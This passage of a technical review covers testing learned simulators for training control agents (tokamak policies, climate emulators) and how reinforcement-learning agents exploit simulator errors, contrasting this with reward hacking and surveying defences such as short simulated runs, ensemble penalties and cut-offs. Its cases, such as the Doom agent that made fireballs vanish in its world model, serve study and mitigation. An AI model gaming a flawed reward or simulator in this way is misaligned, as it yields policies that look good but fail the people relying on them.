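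The team then trained a policy in each of the four models with the most data and ran it, unchanged, in the reference simulator. They tested each policy on three current targets under standard physics and on the same three under altered physics. Each of these six tests lasted 400 steps (0.4 seconds) unless the simulator stopped it early. The team also trained a second policy in each model with random noise added to its actions.

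| Training data | Forecast error | Tests completed | Average share of test lasted | Shortest run | Completed after practice with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither varied | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Physics varied | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 94.2% | 3 of 6 |
| Current varied | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 68.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Both varied | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 43.2% | 1 of 6 |

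The worst forecaster gave the worst policy, but among the other three models, worse forecasters gave better policies. The policy from the model with an error of 0.708 lasted 99.0% of the test on average, against 90.5% for the policy from the best forecaster. It did so even though most of the tests required a substantial change in current, which the 0.708 model had never seen in training. On runs with a ramped current and standard physics, that model's forecast error was eight times that of the best forecaster.

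This reversal rests on very little evidence. Each of the two policies failed only one test, the same one, and their averages differ only because one lasted 377 steps in it and the other 173. Another round of training could plausibly change the order. All five failures in the main comparison also occurred under standard physics, which is hard to explain if the altered physics was harder. The study is good evidence that a low forecast error does not guarantee a durable policy, but it does not reliably show which data set is best.

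The result for action noise is clearer: policies trained with it completed 5 of 24 tests, against 19 of 24 without it, and the average run fell from 373 steps to 208. Engineers often add such noise during training to make a policy more robust. The policies trained without noise also completed all five of those tests, with an error in plasma current of 10 kiloamperes, compared with 25 with noise. The noise may have pushed practice runs into states that the learned models predicted badly, but the team did not test this. They tried only one noise setting, so a weaker one might do no harm. Noise during data collection has a different purpose, which is to show the model what happens when the actions change.

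Only one policy was trained for each combination of model and training method, and each policy ran once per test. Only the models trained on varied physics received the physical properties as an input, so the benefits of wider data and of the extra input are hard to separate. This does not affect the comparison between 99.0% and 90.5%, because both models had the extra input. Runs under varied conditions also contain more variety, so equal numbers of runs don't provide equal amounts of information. None of these policies ran on the real tokamak.

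### A test procedure

Builders can avoid several of these problems by holding out whole runs for testing. Neighbouring moments in a run are nearly identical, so if some are used for training and others for testing, the model can score well by memorizing the training data. The tokamak team kept complete runs together for this reason. Builders should also hold out all the runs from some conditions, because the model trained on the narrowest data seemed excellent until it was tested on a different kind of run.

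In the next check, the tester applies two different actions from the same starting state and compares the predicted difference between the outcomes with the real one. The faulty flask model would fail at once because it predicts no difference. A reference simulator can return to the same state for the second action, but a chemist would need two closely matched flasks and would have to keep both actions within safe limits. For real robots, Yu and colleagues suggest at least a few such comparisons, along with trials of three to five policies of clearly different strength.

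After training, the policy should be tested in a reference simulator that does not share the learned model's gaps. Sonker and colleagues tested their policies in a second learned model with a different architecture. Their preferred policy ranked first in both models, but the simplest policy's rank at controlling the plasma's rotation rose from last of five in the first model to second in the other. Both models were trained on past DIII-D shots, so testing in either could show little about situations missing from those shots. A simulator based on equations is a more independent check, though it also has errors. The one for EXL-50U reproduced the main trends of its calibration shot but not every detail.

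The results should include the worst case as well as the mean. One policy lasted 90.5% of the test on average, but its worst run ended before the halfway point, and on a real machine one such failure can be enough to cause damage. Testers should also repeat the training, since a single policy may do well by chance. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, put 14 networks inside a simulation of a collapsing star to replace one part of the physics. Larger forecast errors correlated with longer runs before the simulation crashed (0.73), but the correlation vanished when the researchers allowed for differences between families of networks. When comparing designs, they retrained each one at least five times from different random starting points, because single runs were unreliable.

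A simulation can also keep running after it has become inaccurate. One of Thümmler and Kuroda's runs switched back to the exact solver whenever the network encountered unfamiliar conditions. It never crashed, but after 6,000 steps the density was 19.9% too low. Tests should therefore report tracking errors as well as how long each run lasted. The size of the errors also helps engineers decide how much safety margin to leave. Halilovic and colleagues had their controller aim at least 13 K below the upper temperature limit, and the simulated steel stayed under the limit on every path they tested.

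## Testing climate emulators outside the conditions they learned from

A climate emulator is a fast, learned approximation of the atmosphere, the ocean or a slower climate model. It takes maps of current conditions, such as temperature, wind and humidity, and computes the same maps for a short time later. ACE2, an atmosphere emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, advances six hours at a time, so a simulated year takes 1,460 steps. At every step it also receives the sea surface temperature, sea ice extent, sunlight and carbon dioxide concentration, which it does not compute itself.

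Agents need fast simulators because they practise so many times. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) reports that emulators run hundreds of times faster than climate models based on equations. *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator that simulates 85 years in about a minute and a half on one graphics processor. An agent could complete 10,000 such runs in about ten days. In a simulator 200 times slower, the same runs would take almost six years.

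The emulator learns from past or simulated climates, but the agent uses it to choose between possible futures. Using a model in conditions that differ from its training data is called *distribution shift*. The team that controlled a laser could fix its network's errors by adding sharp corners to the training runs, but climate researchers cannot collect observations from future decades. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) splits climate records since 1979 into five periods and compares each later period with the first. The statistical evidence that conditions had changed grew stronger with each later period. An agent can increase this shift further by trying combinations of gases and particles that have never occurred.

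### Forecasts, stability and forced response

Next week's weather depends mostly on today's, whereas the average weather of the 2080s depends on the gases in the air and the heat in the ocean. A good weather forecaster may therefore be a poor climate emulator. To simulate decades, an emulator must be stable, meaning that its small errors do not build up until the simulated weather becomes absurd. Several current emulators are stable, but a stable emulator may keep producing a realistic version of today's climate even when carbon dioxide levels change. An agent needs an emulator that also reproduces the *forced response*, the change in climate caused by an outside influence such as greenhouse gases rather than by natural variation.

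In ordinary training, an emulator that ignores the warming trend would score almost as well as one that captures it, because the trend is tiny at each time step. Land warmed by 0.96 K between 1981 and 2014, according to Baxter's team. Spread over 34 years of six-hour steps, that is about 0.00002 K per step, while the temperature at one place can change by several degrees in the same six hours.

Some methods of keeping an emulator stable may suppress its response to new conditions. In *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues, 2025), the emulator generates several candidates for each new state and favours those whose spatial patterns resemble the historical average. This prevents long runs from drifting but assumes that the average pattern does not change with the climate.

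### Training on one season and testing on another

Stanley-Clamp's team proposes training a network on one season and testing it on the others, which requires no simulation of the future. The laws of physics are the same in January and July, but the conditions differ, as they will in a warmer climate. Climate scientists have already used the yearly temperature cycle in a similar way, to narrow estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

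The team measured the size of each shift by its *energy distance*. If X and X′ are random draws from one season, and Y and Y′ from another, this is

2·E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where E stands for the average. Suppose winter days are 0 or 2 °C, equally often, and summer days are 10 or 12 °C. A winter day and a summer day differ by 10 degrees on average, while two days from the same season differ by 1 degree. The energy distance is 2 × 10 − 1 − 1 = 18. For two identical seasons it would be zero.

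Summer may also be harder to predict than winter, whatever the training data. The team therefore divided a winter-trained network's error on summer data by the error of the same design trained on summer. A ratio of 1 means the shift did not increase the error. They trained seven designs on each of four seasons in four regions, from three random starting points, which made 336 networks. Testing each one on the three other seasons gave 1,008 results.

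The error ratio generally rose with the energy distance across regions, seasons and designs, although networks predicted some outputs better after training on a different season. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested only networks that serve as components of a climate model, each calculating the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes within a single grid cell. They did not test ACE2 or other whole-atmosphere emulators, so their experiment is too narrow to support their conclusion that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to work beyond its training data.

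A separate experiment tested whether seasonal change can stand in for climate change. Up to 200 small networks estimated monthly rainfall from temperature, moisture and the height of a pressure level. The team trained each design on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one, and separately trained it on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that did better in the warmer season also did better in the later years. The link was unreliable where the climate had changed too little to separate good designs from bad ones.

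The seasonal test is therefore an easy way to reject weak designs, but passing it is only modest evidence that an emulator's forced response is correct. Seasons change sunlight rather than greenhouse gas concentrations, and they reverse before the deep ocean can respond. The hottest summers of a much warmer world will also be hotter than any season on record.

In the same work, a physical formula for radiation reaching the ground, with only 38 adjustable constants, was the most robust method across seasons but the least accurate in the season used to calibrate it. As a partial remedy, the team trained separate small networks for clear and cloudy skies and gave each one only the relevant inputs. These were more robust than ordinary networks and more accurate than the formula.

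### Eight emulators over a warmer ocean

A harsher test is to warm the ocean beyond anything in the training data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight emulators trained on ERA5, mainly on the years 1979 to 2014. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based weather model. Each emulator received the sea-surface temperatures and computed the atmosphere above them. Most reproduced the average historical climate more closely than a conventional climate model, GFDL-CM4, but they had the advantage of being trained on ERA5, which was also the standard for the comparison.

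The organisers then asked for runs with the sea surface 2 K and 4 K warmer everywhere. In physics-based models, the air over the ocean warms by about as much as the water, and the air over land warms more.

| Emulator | How it works | Response to the warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Equations plus a network | Close to the physics-based model |
| DLESyM | Network only | Close to the physics-based model |
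| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Network only | Warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Network only | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |

Five of the six purely learned emulators departed from the physics-based model. NeuralGCM, a Google hybrid that solves equations for the large-scale motion of the air, did much better. DLESyM, the sixth learned emulator, shows that such equations are not strictly necessary, but its handling of missing data may have helped. It fills in sea temperatures across the continents by interpolation, so the extra 4 K reached its land cells too. In cBottle and MD-1.5, the filler value over land stayed constant. The two ArchesWeather models also used a constant but did not cool, so Henn and colleagues doubt that the handling of missing data explains the whole pattern.

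A uniform 4 K warming with no change in carbon dioxide is a hypothetical test rather than a forecast, and no observations exist to check the results against. An emulator that fails the test may still be useful for studying the recent past. The failure is more serious for an agent trained in it, because if the agent's actions could warm the sea in ACE2.1, it would learn that warming the sea cools the land.

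### The right trend for the wrong reason

In November 2026, Baxter and colleagues showed that an emulator can match the historical trend for the wrong reasons. They ran the original ACE2, which receives carbon dioxide as an input, 37 times with the observed rise in carbon dioxide and 37 times with it held constant. The emulator reproduced the warming of the land when carbon dioxide rose, but when it was held constant the land did not warm at all, even though sea-surface temperatures still rose as observed.

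In physics-based models, by contrast, land still warms by 0.60 K over 34 years when researchers hold greenhouse gases and other outside influences at pre-industrial levels but let the sea warm as observed. It warms by 0.90 K when everything varies. Most of the land warming in these models therefore comes through the ocean. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together in ACE2's training data, so the network could use either to predict the trend. An agent trained in ACE2 would probably overrate measures that lower carbon dioxide without affecting the sea, and underrate measures that cool the sea directly, such as brightening clouds.

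Removing carbon dioxide from the inputs does not solve the problem. The organisers of the intercomparison removed it because a network can use a steadily rising number as a clock and learn when particular events happened. ACE2.1, retrained without carbon dioxide, barely warmed over land. Most of the other emulators correctly showed the stratosphere cooling, but they had no input that could physically cause it. They had presumably learned to infer the cooling from sea temperatures, which would give the wrong answer if an agent changed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide independently.

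The clearest case of memorization involves winds high above the equator, which switch direction roughly every 14 months. In cBottle, an emulator from NVIDIA, these winds had a correlation of 0.98 with the record until 2014, but −0.1 from 2015, when the training data ended.

NeuralGCM again did better, following the observed land temperatures closely. One version also reproduced the warming of the upper tropical atmosphere, which physics-based models exaggerate by almost a factor of two. But the choice of emulator matters far more than the choice of physics-based model. Excluding the most extreme 5% of runs at each end, the land trends of the emulators in the intercomparison ranged from −0.28 to 1.18 K over the 34 years, compared with 0.63 to 1.06 K for the physics-based models.

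### Why a longer record may not help

Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, argues that an emulator can reproduce a system's natural variation and still respond wrongly to an outside influence. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a temperature's deviation from normal, x, shrinks by 10% a month and also receives a random nudge:

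x_new = 0.9x + nudge.

Suppose instead that x has no memory of its own and equals a hidden quantity y, such as the heat in an unmeasured layer of water, and that y follows the same rule. The two systems produce statistically identical records of x, however long they run. But if an outside influence adds 0.1 degrees to x every month, the first system warms by 1 degree on average, because at that point it loses as much each month as the influence adds. In the second system, x rises by only 0.1 degrees because the influence doesn't affect y.

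Falasca trained neural emulators on very long runs of a simple simulated system with three variables. An emulator that received all three variables reproduced both the natural variation and the responses to disturbances. When some were missing, the emulator's accuracy depended on which variables it received and how it represented the others. No one observes the full state of the real climate, so he doubts that general-purpose emulators will respond reliably and recommends smaller models built for particular questions.

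The argument shows that past variation may be insufficient, which leaves open how much an emulator can learn from it in practice.

### A test from 6,000 years ago

An ocean emulator trained only on natural variation provides some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Falasca's argument. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained the emulator on almost 300 years of output from a climate model with constant greenhouse gases and a constant orbit. They then gave it winds, surface heat and sunlight from the same model's simulation of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when a different orbit changed the seasons.

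The climate model's own simulated ocean served as the correct answer for comparison. The test also separates responding to different conditions from extrapolating beyond the training data, because at most 0.01% of the mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities in any region lay outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7% in a run where carbon dioxide had doubled.

The emulator reproduced the pattern of the changed seasons in the upper 500 metres of the Pacific with a correlation of 0.87, but at two-thirds of the correct strength. Two simpler methods, which inferred the ocean's state directly from the surface conditions, had correlations of 0.13 and 0.27. The emulator had therefore learned something about how the ocean itself evolves.

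The emulator did worse on the lasting change in temperature. Its correlation with the climate model was 0.37 for the top 200 metres and 0.01 for the layer between 200 and 1,000 metres, where it missed a slow, widespread cooling. Its surface heat input also came from a finished simulation and partly reflected how the ocean had already responded. An agent's emulator would lack this help when testing a new climate policy, because no such simulation would exist.

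As with the tokamak models, a lower forecast error did not guarantee a better result. Subel and Zanna found that, late in training, emulators trained on the constant climate became less accurate in their response to the new one.

### Learning from varied causes

Climate models can produce runs in which the causes of change vary separately, which the historical record cannot provide. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) applies this idea to ACE2. When trained only on historical conditions, ACE2 cools the land in response to 4 K of ocean warming, although its rainfall response is surprisingly realistic. Baxter and colleagues report that training it on physics-based simulations in which carbon dioxide no longer rises in step with time separates the effects of carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature more plausibly. Emulators trained only on observations cannot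 use this remedy, because there is only one historical record.

Clyne and colleagues trained their emulator on a French climate model's simulations of the past and of five future scenarios. They then tested it on a scenario left out of training, in which carbon dioxide peaks in mid-century and then falls. In the 2090s, its typical error in land temperature was 0.97 K, compared with 1.10 K for an established statistical method that used the climate model's own annual temperatures as input. On another held-out scenario, the statistical method was slightly better. These differences are small, since retraining the emulator from a different random start could change its error by about a fifth.

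The emulator did much worse when the team changed one gas at a time. Holding nitrous oxide at its pre-industrial level cooled the simulated planet by 2.0 K by 2100, ten times the expected 0.2 K. Nitrous oxide had risen together with carbon dioxide in the training scenarios, so the emulator attributed to it some of the warming caused by carbon dioxide. An agent seeking the cheapest way to limit warming would concentrate on nitrous oxide and, in reality, get about a tenth of the predicted cooling.

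The emulator also warmed too quickly when carbon dioxide was abruptly quadrupled, coming within 1 K of its final temperature in the first five years. A version with the same architecture but a simpler training objective warmed gradually, much as the climate model did, gaining 3.5 K between the first five years and the years just before year 80. In the emulator that warmed too quickly, a climate policy's consequences would appear decades early, so an agent with a short effective horizon would seem to be planning for the long term.

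Causal emulators use networks structured to separate the effects of different causes. *Learning Hierarchical Causal Representations of the Effects of Forcings on Temperature* (2026) describes one in which carbon dioxide and methane affect a single global variable, while local air pollution affects 48 regional variables. After training on the past and two milder scenarios, the emulator captured the stronger warming in a third scenario but overestimated the trend. In the emulator, adding soot over East Asia warmed the region and adding sulphur dioxide cooled it, as expected.

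This design does not guarantee that the emulator will distinguish carbon dioxide from methane, since both act through the same variable. The earlier emulator by Hickman and colleagues recovered known causal links from artificial data with high accuracy. But those data contained no outside influences, so the result provides little evidence about forced responses.

### What to test before an agent optimises

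The most important inputs to test are the ones the agent will control. Testers should change each one separately and compare the size, direction and timing of the response with a reference simulator's. Clyne's team had two versions of their emulator with almost the same temperature error, 0.99 and 0.98 K, but the second wrongly predicted that removing methane would warm the planet. The mistake showed up only when each gas was tested separately.

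Inputs also need testing in combination. Subel and Zanna's ocean emulator responded to combined influences with roughly the sum of its responses to each one alone. An emulator like this could fail to predict that two measures work badly together when each works well alone.

Falasca offers an efficient way to test how an emulator responds to small changes. The tester gives the system a brief push, averages the response over many runs, and repeats this for each variable of interest. If the response is roughly proportional to the push, the results can be added up over time to predict the effect of any small, changing influence. He recommends checking the variance as well as the mean, because an emulator can get the average right and the spread wrong. An agent trying to prevent heatwaves needs both to be right. Large changes need their own tests, including one that applies a sudden change and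 runs long enough for the ocean to respond.

The emulator's energy budget is also worth checking. Clyne and colleagues compared the energy that the simulated air and upper ocean gained each month with the net flow of energy at the surface. If the two disagree, a climate policy may appear to cool the planet when the emulator has merely lost heat. Another useful test compares the emulator with a simple network that receives only the outside influences as input. In the mid-Holocene test, such a network reproduced the change in strong El Niño events below the surface about as well as the full emulator did, so the emulator's success on that measure was not evidence that it had learned ocean dynamics.

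A single physics-based model is a weak standard because it has its own errors. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) uses 4 K warming runs from seven physics-based models. Comparing an emulator with several models shows whether it falls within their range, and researchers should test the agent's best climate policies again in the same models. But the models also share some errors. Both physics-based models and emulators underestimate how much summer winds over Europe have changed since 1981, so a climate policy meant to protect European summers could pass all of these tests even if it relied on incorrect wind projections.

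## How agents exploit a simulator's errors, and how training can limit it

Training favours whichever policy scores best in the simulator, so an error that makes a bad policy look good can do more harm than a larger error elsewhere. Suppose an agent runs a chemical reactor at one of two settings. The slow setting earns a reward of 0.4 an hour, and the catalyst never fails. The fast setting earns 1 an hour, but at the end of each hour the catalyst has a 2% chance of failing, after which the reactor earns nothing.

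The builder has records of 100 hours at the fast setting, with one failure, and so sets the simulator's failure rate to 1% per hour. This mistake is easy to make because, at a true rate of 2%, 100 hours of records would contain at most one failure about 40% of the time.

With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 hours, so the slow setting is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40. If the catalyst fails with probability p each hour, the fast setting is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), because each later hour counts only if the catalyst has survived.

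| | Slow setting | Fast setting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the simulator (1% failures) | 40 | 50.3 | Fast |
| In reality (2% failures) | 40 | 33.6 | Slow |

An error of one percentage point has reversed the ranking of the two settings, but it does so only at horizons between 76 and 151 hours. At shorter horizons the fast setting is better both in the simulator and in reality, and at longer ones the slow setting is.

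Real agents choose among far more than two policies, so they are more likely to pick one that the simulator greatly overestimates. Suppose 100 policies are each worth exactly 40, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount, typically about 3. The best-looking policy will appear to be worth about 47.5. With 10,000 policies, it will appear to be worth about 51.5, though each is still worth 40. If some bad policies lead to situations that the simulator predicts poorly, a thorough search is likely to find one.

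### A definition and a theorem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, defines model exploitation as this kind of reversal. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect in reality, and Ĵ(π) the total it can expect in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

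The paper's main theorem implies that almost every imperfect simulator is exploitable if the policies available to the agent include at least one policy and every small adjustment of its action probabilities. The only exceptions are when the simulator ranks all the available policies exactly as they rank in reality, when they all score equally in the simulator, or when they all score equally in reality.

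The proof uses small changes to the action probabilities. If a change raises the real total and lowers the simulated one, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. Such a change exists unless both totals rise most steeply in exactly the same direction. The paper shows that if the two directions match throughout even a small region of policies, the simulator must rank every policy correctly.

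Limiting the agent to good policies does not avoid the problem. The theorem also applies to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small the margin, and to policies that are almost deterministic. But it does not show how large the reversal is or whether training will find it. Two policies worth 40.00 and 40.01 count as a reversed pair if the simulator ranks them in the opposite order, though few engineers would care about such a small difference.

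### How exploitation differs from reward hacking

In *reward hacking*, the reward is wrong. If the reactor's reward counted litres of liquid instead of grams of product, an agent could raise its score by adding water. A perfect simulator would not prevent this, and might help the agent find it sooner. In model exploitation, the reward is right but the simulated consequences are wrong, so a perfect simulator would prevent it.

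Simulator exploitation and faulty rewards are closely related mathematically. Whenever an agent exploits a simulator's errors, one can construct a faulty reward that would favour the same bad policy in the real system. But simulator errors cannot reproduce the effect of every faulty reward. For example, if one reward function rewards pressing a left-hand button and another rewards pressing the right-hand one, the two conflict, but no mistake about what happens after a press can change which button is rewarded.

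When an agent chooses from a finite list of policies, reward hacking can be avoided under mild conditions, because there is always an imperfect reward that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same conditions don't guarantee an equally harmless imperfect simulator. Its counterexample is less worrying than it sounds, because every possible simulator ranks the task's three policies correctly. A short list of policies can still be safe from exploitation, but someone has to check each case.

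### The simulation lemma and the safe horizon

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's simulated total can be from its real one. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the simulator gets them right. Let d be its largest one-step error, meaning the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next state, over all states and actions. For the reactor, d is 0.01. The lemma states that the two totals differ by at most

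γd/(1 − γ)².

For the reactor this comes to 99, which is almost no help, because no policy can earn more than 100. With d = 0.02 the limit would be 198. The usual proof in effect adds another 1% of error at each step without capping the total at 100%.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, tracked how much of the simulated and real probability still overlaps. If d is 0.01, at least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so at least 37% is left after 100 steps. For an effective horizon of h steps, their limit on the difference is

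h − h/(1 + (h − 1)d).

The formula gives a limit of about 50 for the reactor, where the actual error at the fast setting is 16.7. No lower limit would hold in general, because the error would equal the formula's limit if the real catalyst never failed and the simulated one failed 1% of the time. Lobel and Parr also show that a policy trained to be the best in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by at most twice this limit. The limit doubles because the simulator's estimate might be too low for the best policy and too high for the one that training selects.

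The safe horizon comes from turning this formula around. Let e be the largest reversal that a designer will tolerate, so that the simulator and reality must never prefer opposite policies by more than e each. Setting the limit equal to e and solving for h gives

H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)]/2.

No pair of policies can be reversed by more than e at any effective horizon up to H. With e = 1 and d = 0.01, H is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which agrees with the earlier formula, since 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. With d = 0.0001, H is 101, so making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. A quicker and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(e/d), which is 10 and 100 in these two cases.

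This is a worst-case guarantee for systems with a finite number of states and actions, so training can still succeed beyond H. At a horizon of 50 hours, the reactor is far past the limit of 11, but the simulator still leads to the right setting.

The formula is also hard to apply to real equipment. Nobody can measure the largest error over every state and action, and most tests report averages. In a continuous system, d can be far too harsh a measure. If a deterministic simulator predicts 350.1 K and the true temperature is 350.0 K, the two distributions do not overlap, so d is 1 and H falls to 1 + e, the same as for an error of 100 K. The formula is more useful for showing how accuracy and horizon trade off than for choosing γ.

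### False rewards and vanishing fireballs

A single false reward can change what an agent does next. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) used one language model both to play text-adventure games and to simulate them. In a simulated run of the game *Detective*, the player stood in a closet and tried to dance. The simulator returned a message that dancing was impossible there, but it also added ten points to the score. The player treated this as evidence that amusing actions earn points, and tried singing.

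A copy of the model was trained on the player's choices, so an invented reward could affect how the copy later behaved in the real game. Gou and colleagues present this as an illustration and give no estimate of how often it happened. They did not train the player to raise its simulated score. Reinforcement learning would have made the problem worse, because it would have reinforced dancing for as long as the simulator kept awarding points for it.

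The best-known early case comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. They recorded 10,000 runs of random play in a version of the video game *Doom* where monsters throw fireballs, and trained a world model on the recordings. They then trained an agent entirely inside the world model, rewarding it for each step it survived. In some early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing, or that made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent could also read the world model's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

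Ha and Schmidhuber made the world model harder to exploit by adding randomness to its predictions. A setting called the temperature controlled the amount.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the world model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, agents scored close to the maximum of 2,100 in the world model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which survived 210 steps. The monsters in that world model never fired, so the agents had nothing to learn from. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the world model. Higher temperatures added randomness that made the world model too hard. The researchers chose the temperature by testing in the real game. Randomness does not always help, as the tokamak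 policies trained with noisy actions showed.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, concludes that an agent trained in a world model "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". Current systems have this problem too. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a world model predicted that a robot arm had picked up a cube when the gripper had missed it. A better search for actions could not help, because the false grasp was the best plan in the world model. Retraining on the planner's own failures raised the success rate on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. Exploits have also appeared in work on a humanoid robot, and GCAM-Gym, a simulator for climate policies, has a defect in its temperatures.

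Correcting the world model requires new trials on the real system. The defences below instead change the training so that the agent gains less from errors nobody has found yet.

### Short simulated runs

An agent can avoid some errors by making only short runs in the simulator. The standard method is MBPO, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019. It starts from a state in the real records and lets the current policy act in the world model for k steps. It stores the simulated steps, updates the policy on a mixture of real and simulated data, and then repeats from another recorded state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that starting from real states limits the build-up of errors. If d is 0.01, at least 95% of the simulated probability is still correct after five steps, but only 37% is guaranteed to be correct after 100.

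Gou and colleagues measured the effect of shortening the simulated runs. Their player improved greatly when it could read a record of its earlier attempts, and they tried to train a copy to play as well without it. In the game *Detective*, the copy kept 19% of the improvement when it learned from simulated runs of up to 100 decisions. It kept 68% when each run had two decisions with one simulated response between them, and 87% with one decision and no simulation.

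The average over five games was 57% with one simulated response and 84% with none. The simulated response helped in one game, *Acorncourt*, where the copy outperformed the player it was imitating. A short simulation can therefore help, but in most of these games the simulator's errors outweighed the benefit of its predictions.

An agent trained on five-step runs can have an effective horizon longer than five steps, because it usually adds an estimate of the rewards that would follow the last step. It learns this estimate from the same mixture of real and simulated data. Errors in the estimate can still mislead the agent about the distant future, so short runs alone do not bring it within the safe horizon. Lowering γ would, but the agent would then neglect the slow consequences that matter most for the climate.

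Short runs also limit what the agent can discover. If a catalyst wears out after 50 hours, no five-hour run that starts with a new one will show it, so the records need to include worn catalysts. *WoVR* (2026), a method for training robot policies in a video world model, starts its runs near the moments that decide a task, such as when a gripper touches an object, because a run from the beginning may drift into a false success before then. This works only if the recordings contain such moments and the method can pick them out.

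### Lowering the reward where models disagree

An *ensemble* is a group of world models trained for the same task from different random starting points, often on different samples of the records. Their predictions should be similar where records are plentiful, but often differ where records are scarce and the models have to extrapolate.

At each simulated step, every member predicts the next state from the same state s and action a. If there are N members, with predictions s₁ to s_N and average s̄, one measure of their disagreement is the standard deviation,

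u(s, a) = √[(|s₁ − s̄|² + … + |s_N − s̄|²)/N].

If three members predict temperatures of 352, 354 and 359 K, u is about 2.9 K. Training then replaces the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the general form and describes its purpose as keeping the model from inventing profitable outcomes in unknown regions.

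Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *MOPO* that if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized total in the model cannot exceed its real total. By increasing the penalized total, the agent therefore raises a guaranteed minimum on its real performance. For rewards between 0 and 1, with the error measured as d, λ = γ/(1 − γ) is large enough.

For the reactor, λ would be 99. With u = 0.01 at the fast setting, the penalty is 0.99 an hour, which cuts the reward from 1 to 0.01. The fast setting is then worth about 0.5 in the simulator, so the agent correctly chooses the slow one. The guarantee holds, since the fast setting's true value is 33.6, but the estimate is extremely pessimistic. If the slow setting earned only 0.1 an hour, for a total of 10, the agent would still choose it, even though the fast setting would be worth more than three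 times as much.

The exact correction would be about 0.33 an hour, which is the extra 1% chance of failure multiplied by the 33.6 lost in a failure, discounted by one step. But calculating it requires the fast setting's real value, which is unknown before the policy runs on the real system. Engineers therefore usually choose λ by trial and error and give up the guarantee. In the reactor example, any λ between 21 and 80 would give the right choice in both versions of the problem.

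Too much pessimism also hurts performance in practice. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when its data include expert examples. The more cautious methods in Sonker and colleagues' plasma comparison had similar trouble.

The approach can still be useful on real robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for them from existing recordings. Its world model is trained to predict from its own earlier outputs, as it must during a simulated run, which should make its predictions many steps ahead more reliable.

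A penalty can also apply to disagreement about long-term value. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, use several networks that each estimate the future reward, and define

u = (average estimate) × (standard deviation of the estimates).

If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, u is 250, and their λ of 0.01 gives a penalty of 2.5. Multiplying by the average lets them use the same λ on tasks with very different rewards. Their agent applies the penalty while choosing actions and looks only three steps ahead, so the method combines pessimism with short simulated runs. The agent still relies on the networks' estimates for everything after the third step.

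### Stopping at uncertain states

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in 2020, uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It measures the largest disagreement between any two members of the ensemble. If that disagreement exceeds a threshold, the simulated run ends in a state with a low reward, so the agent learns to avoid whatever led there and cannot gain from anything the models predict beyond that point.

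The threshold is hard to choose. For the reactor, a threshold of 0.005 on an error of 0.01 would rule out the fast setting even where it is much better, while a threshold of 0.02 would allow it despite the error. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes how, for robots too, a strict threshold discards useful practice and a loose one admits states that the model cannot predict. Yu and colleagues prefer MOPO's gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar conditions. A hard stop seems better when one bad step can destroy equipment, as in a tokamak.

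### HaWMPO and hallucinated video

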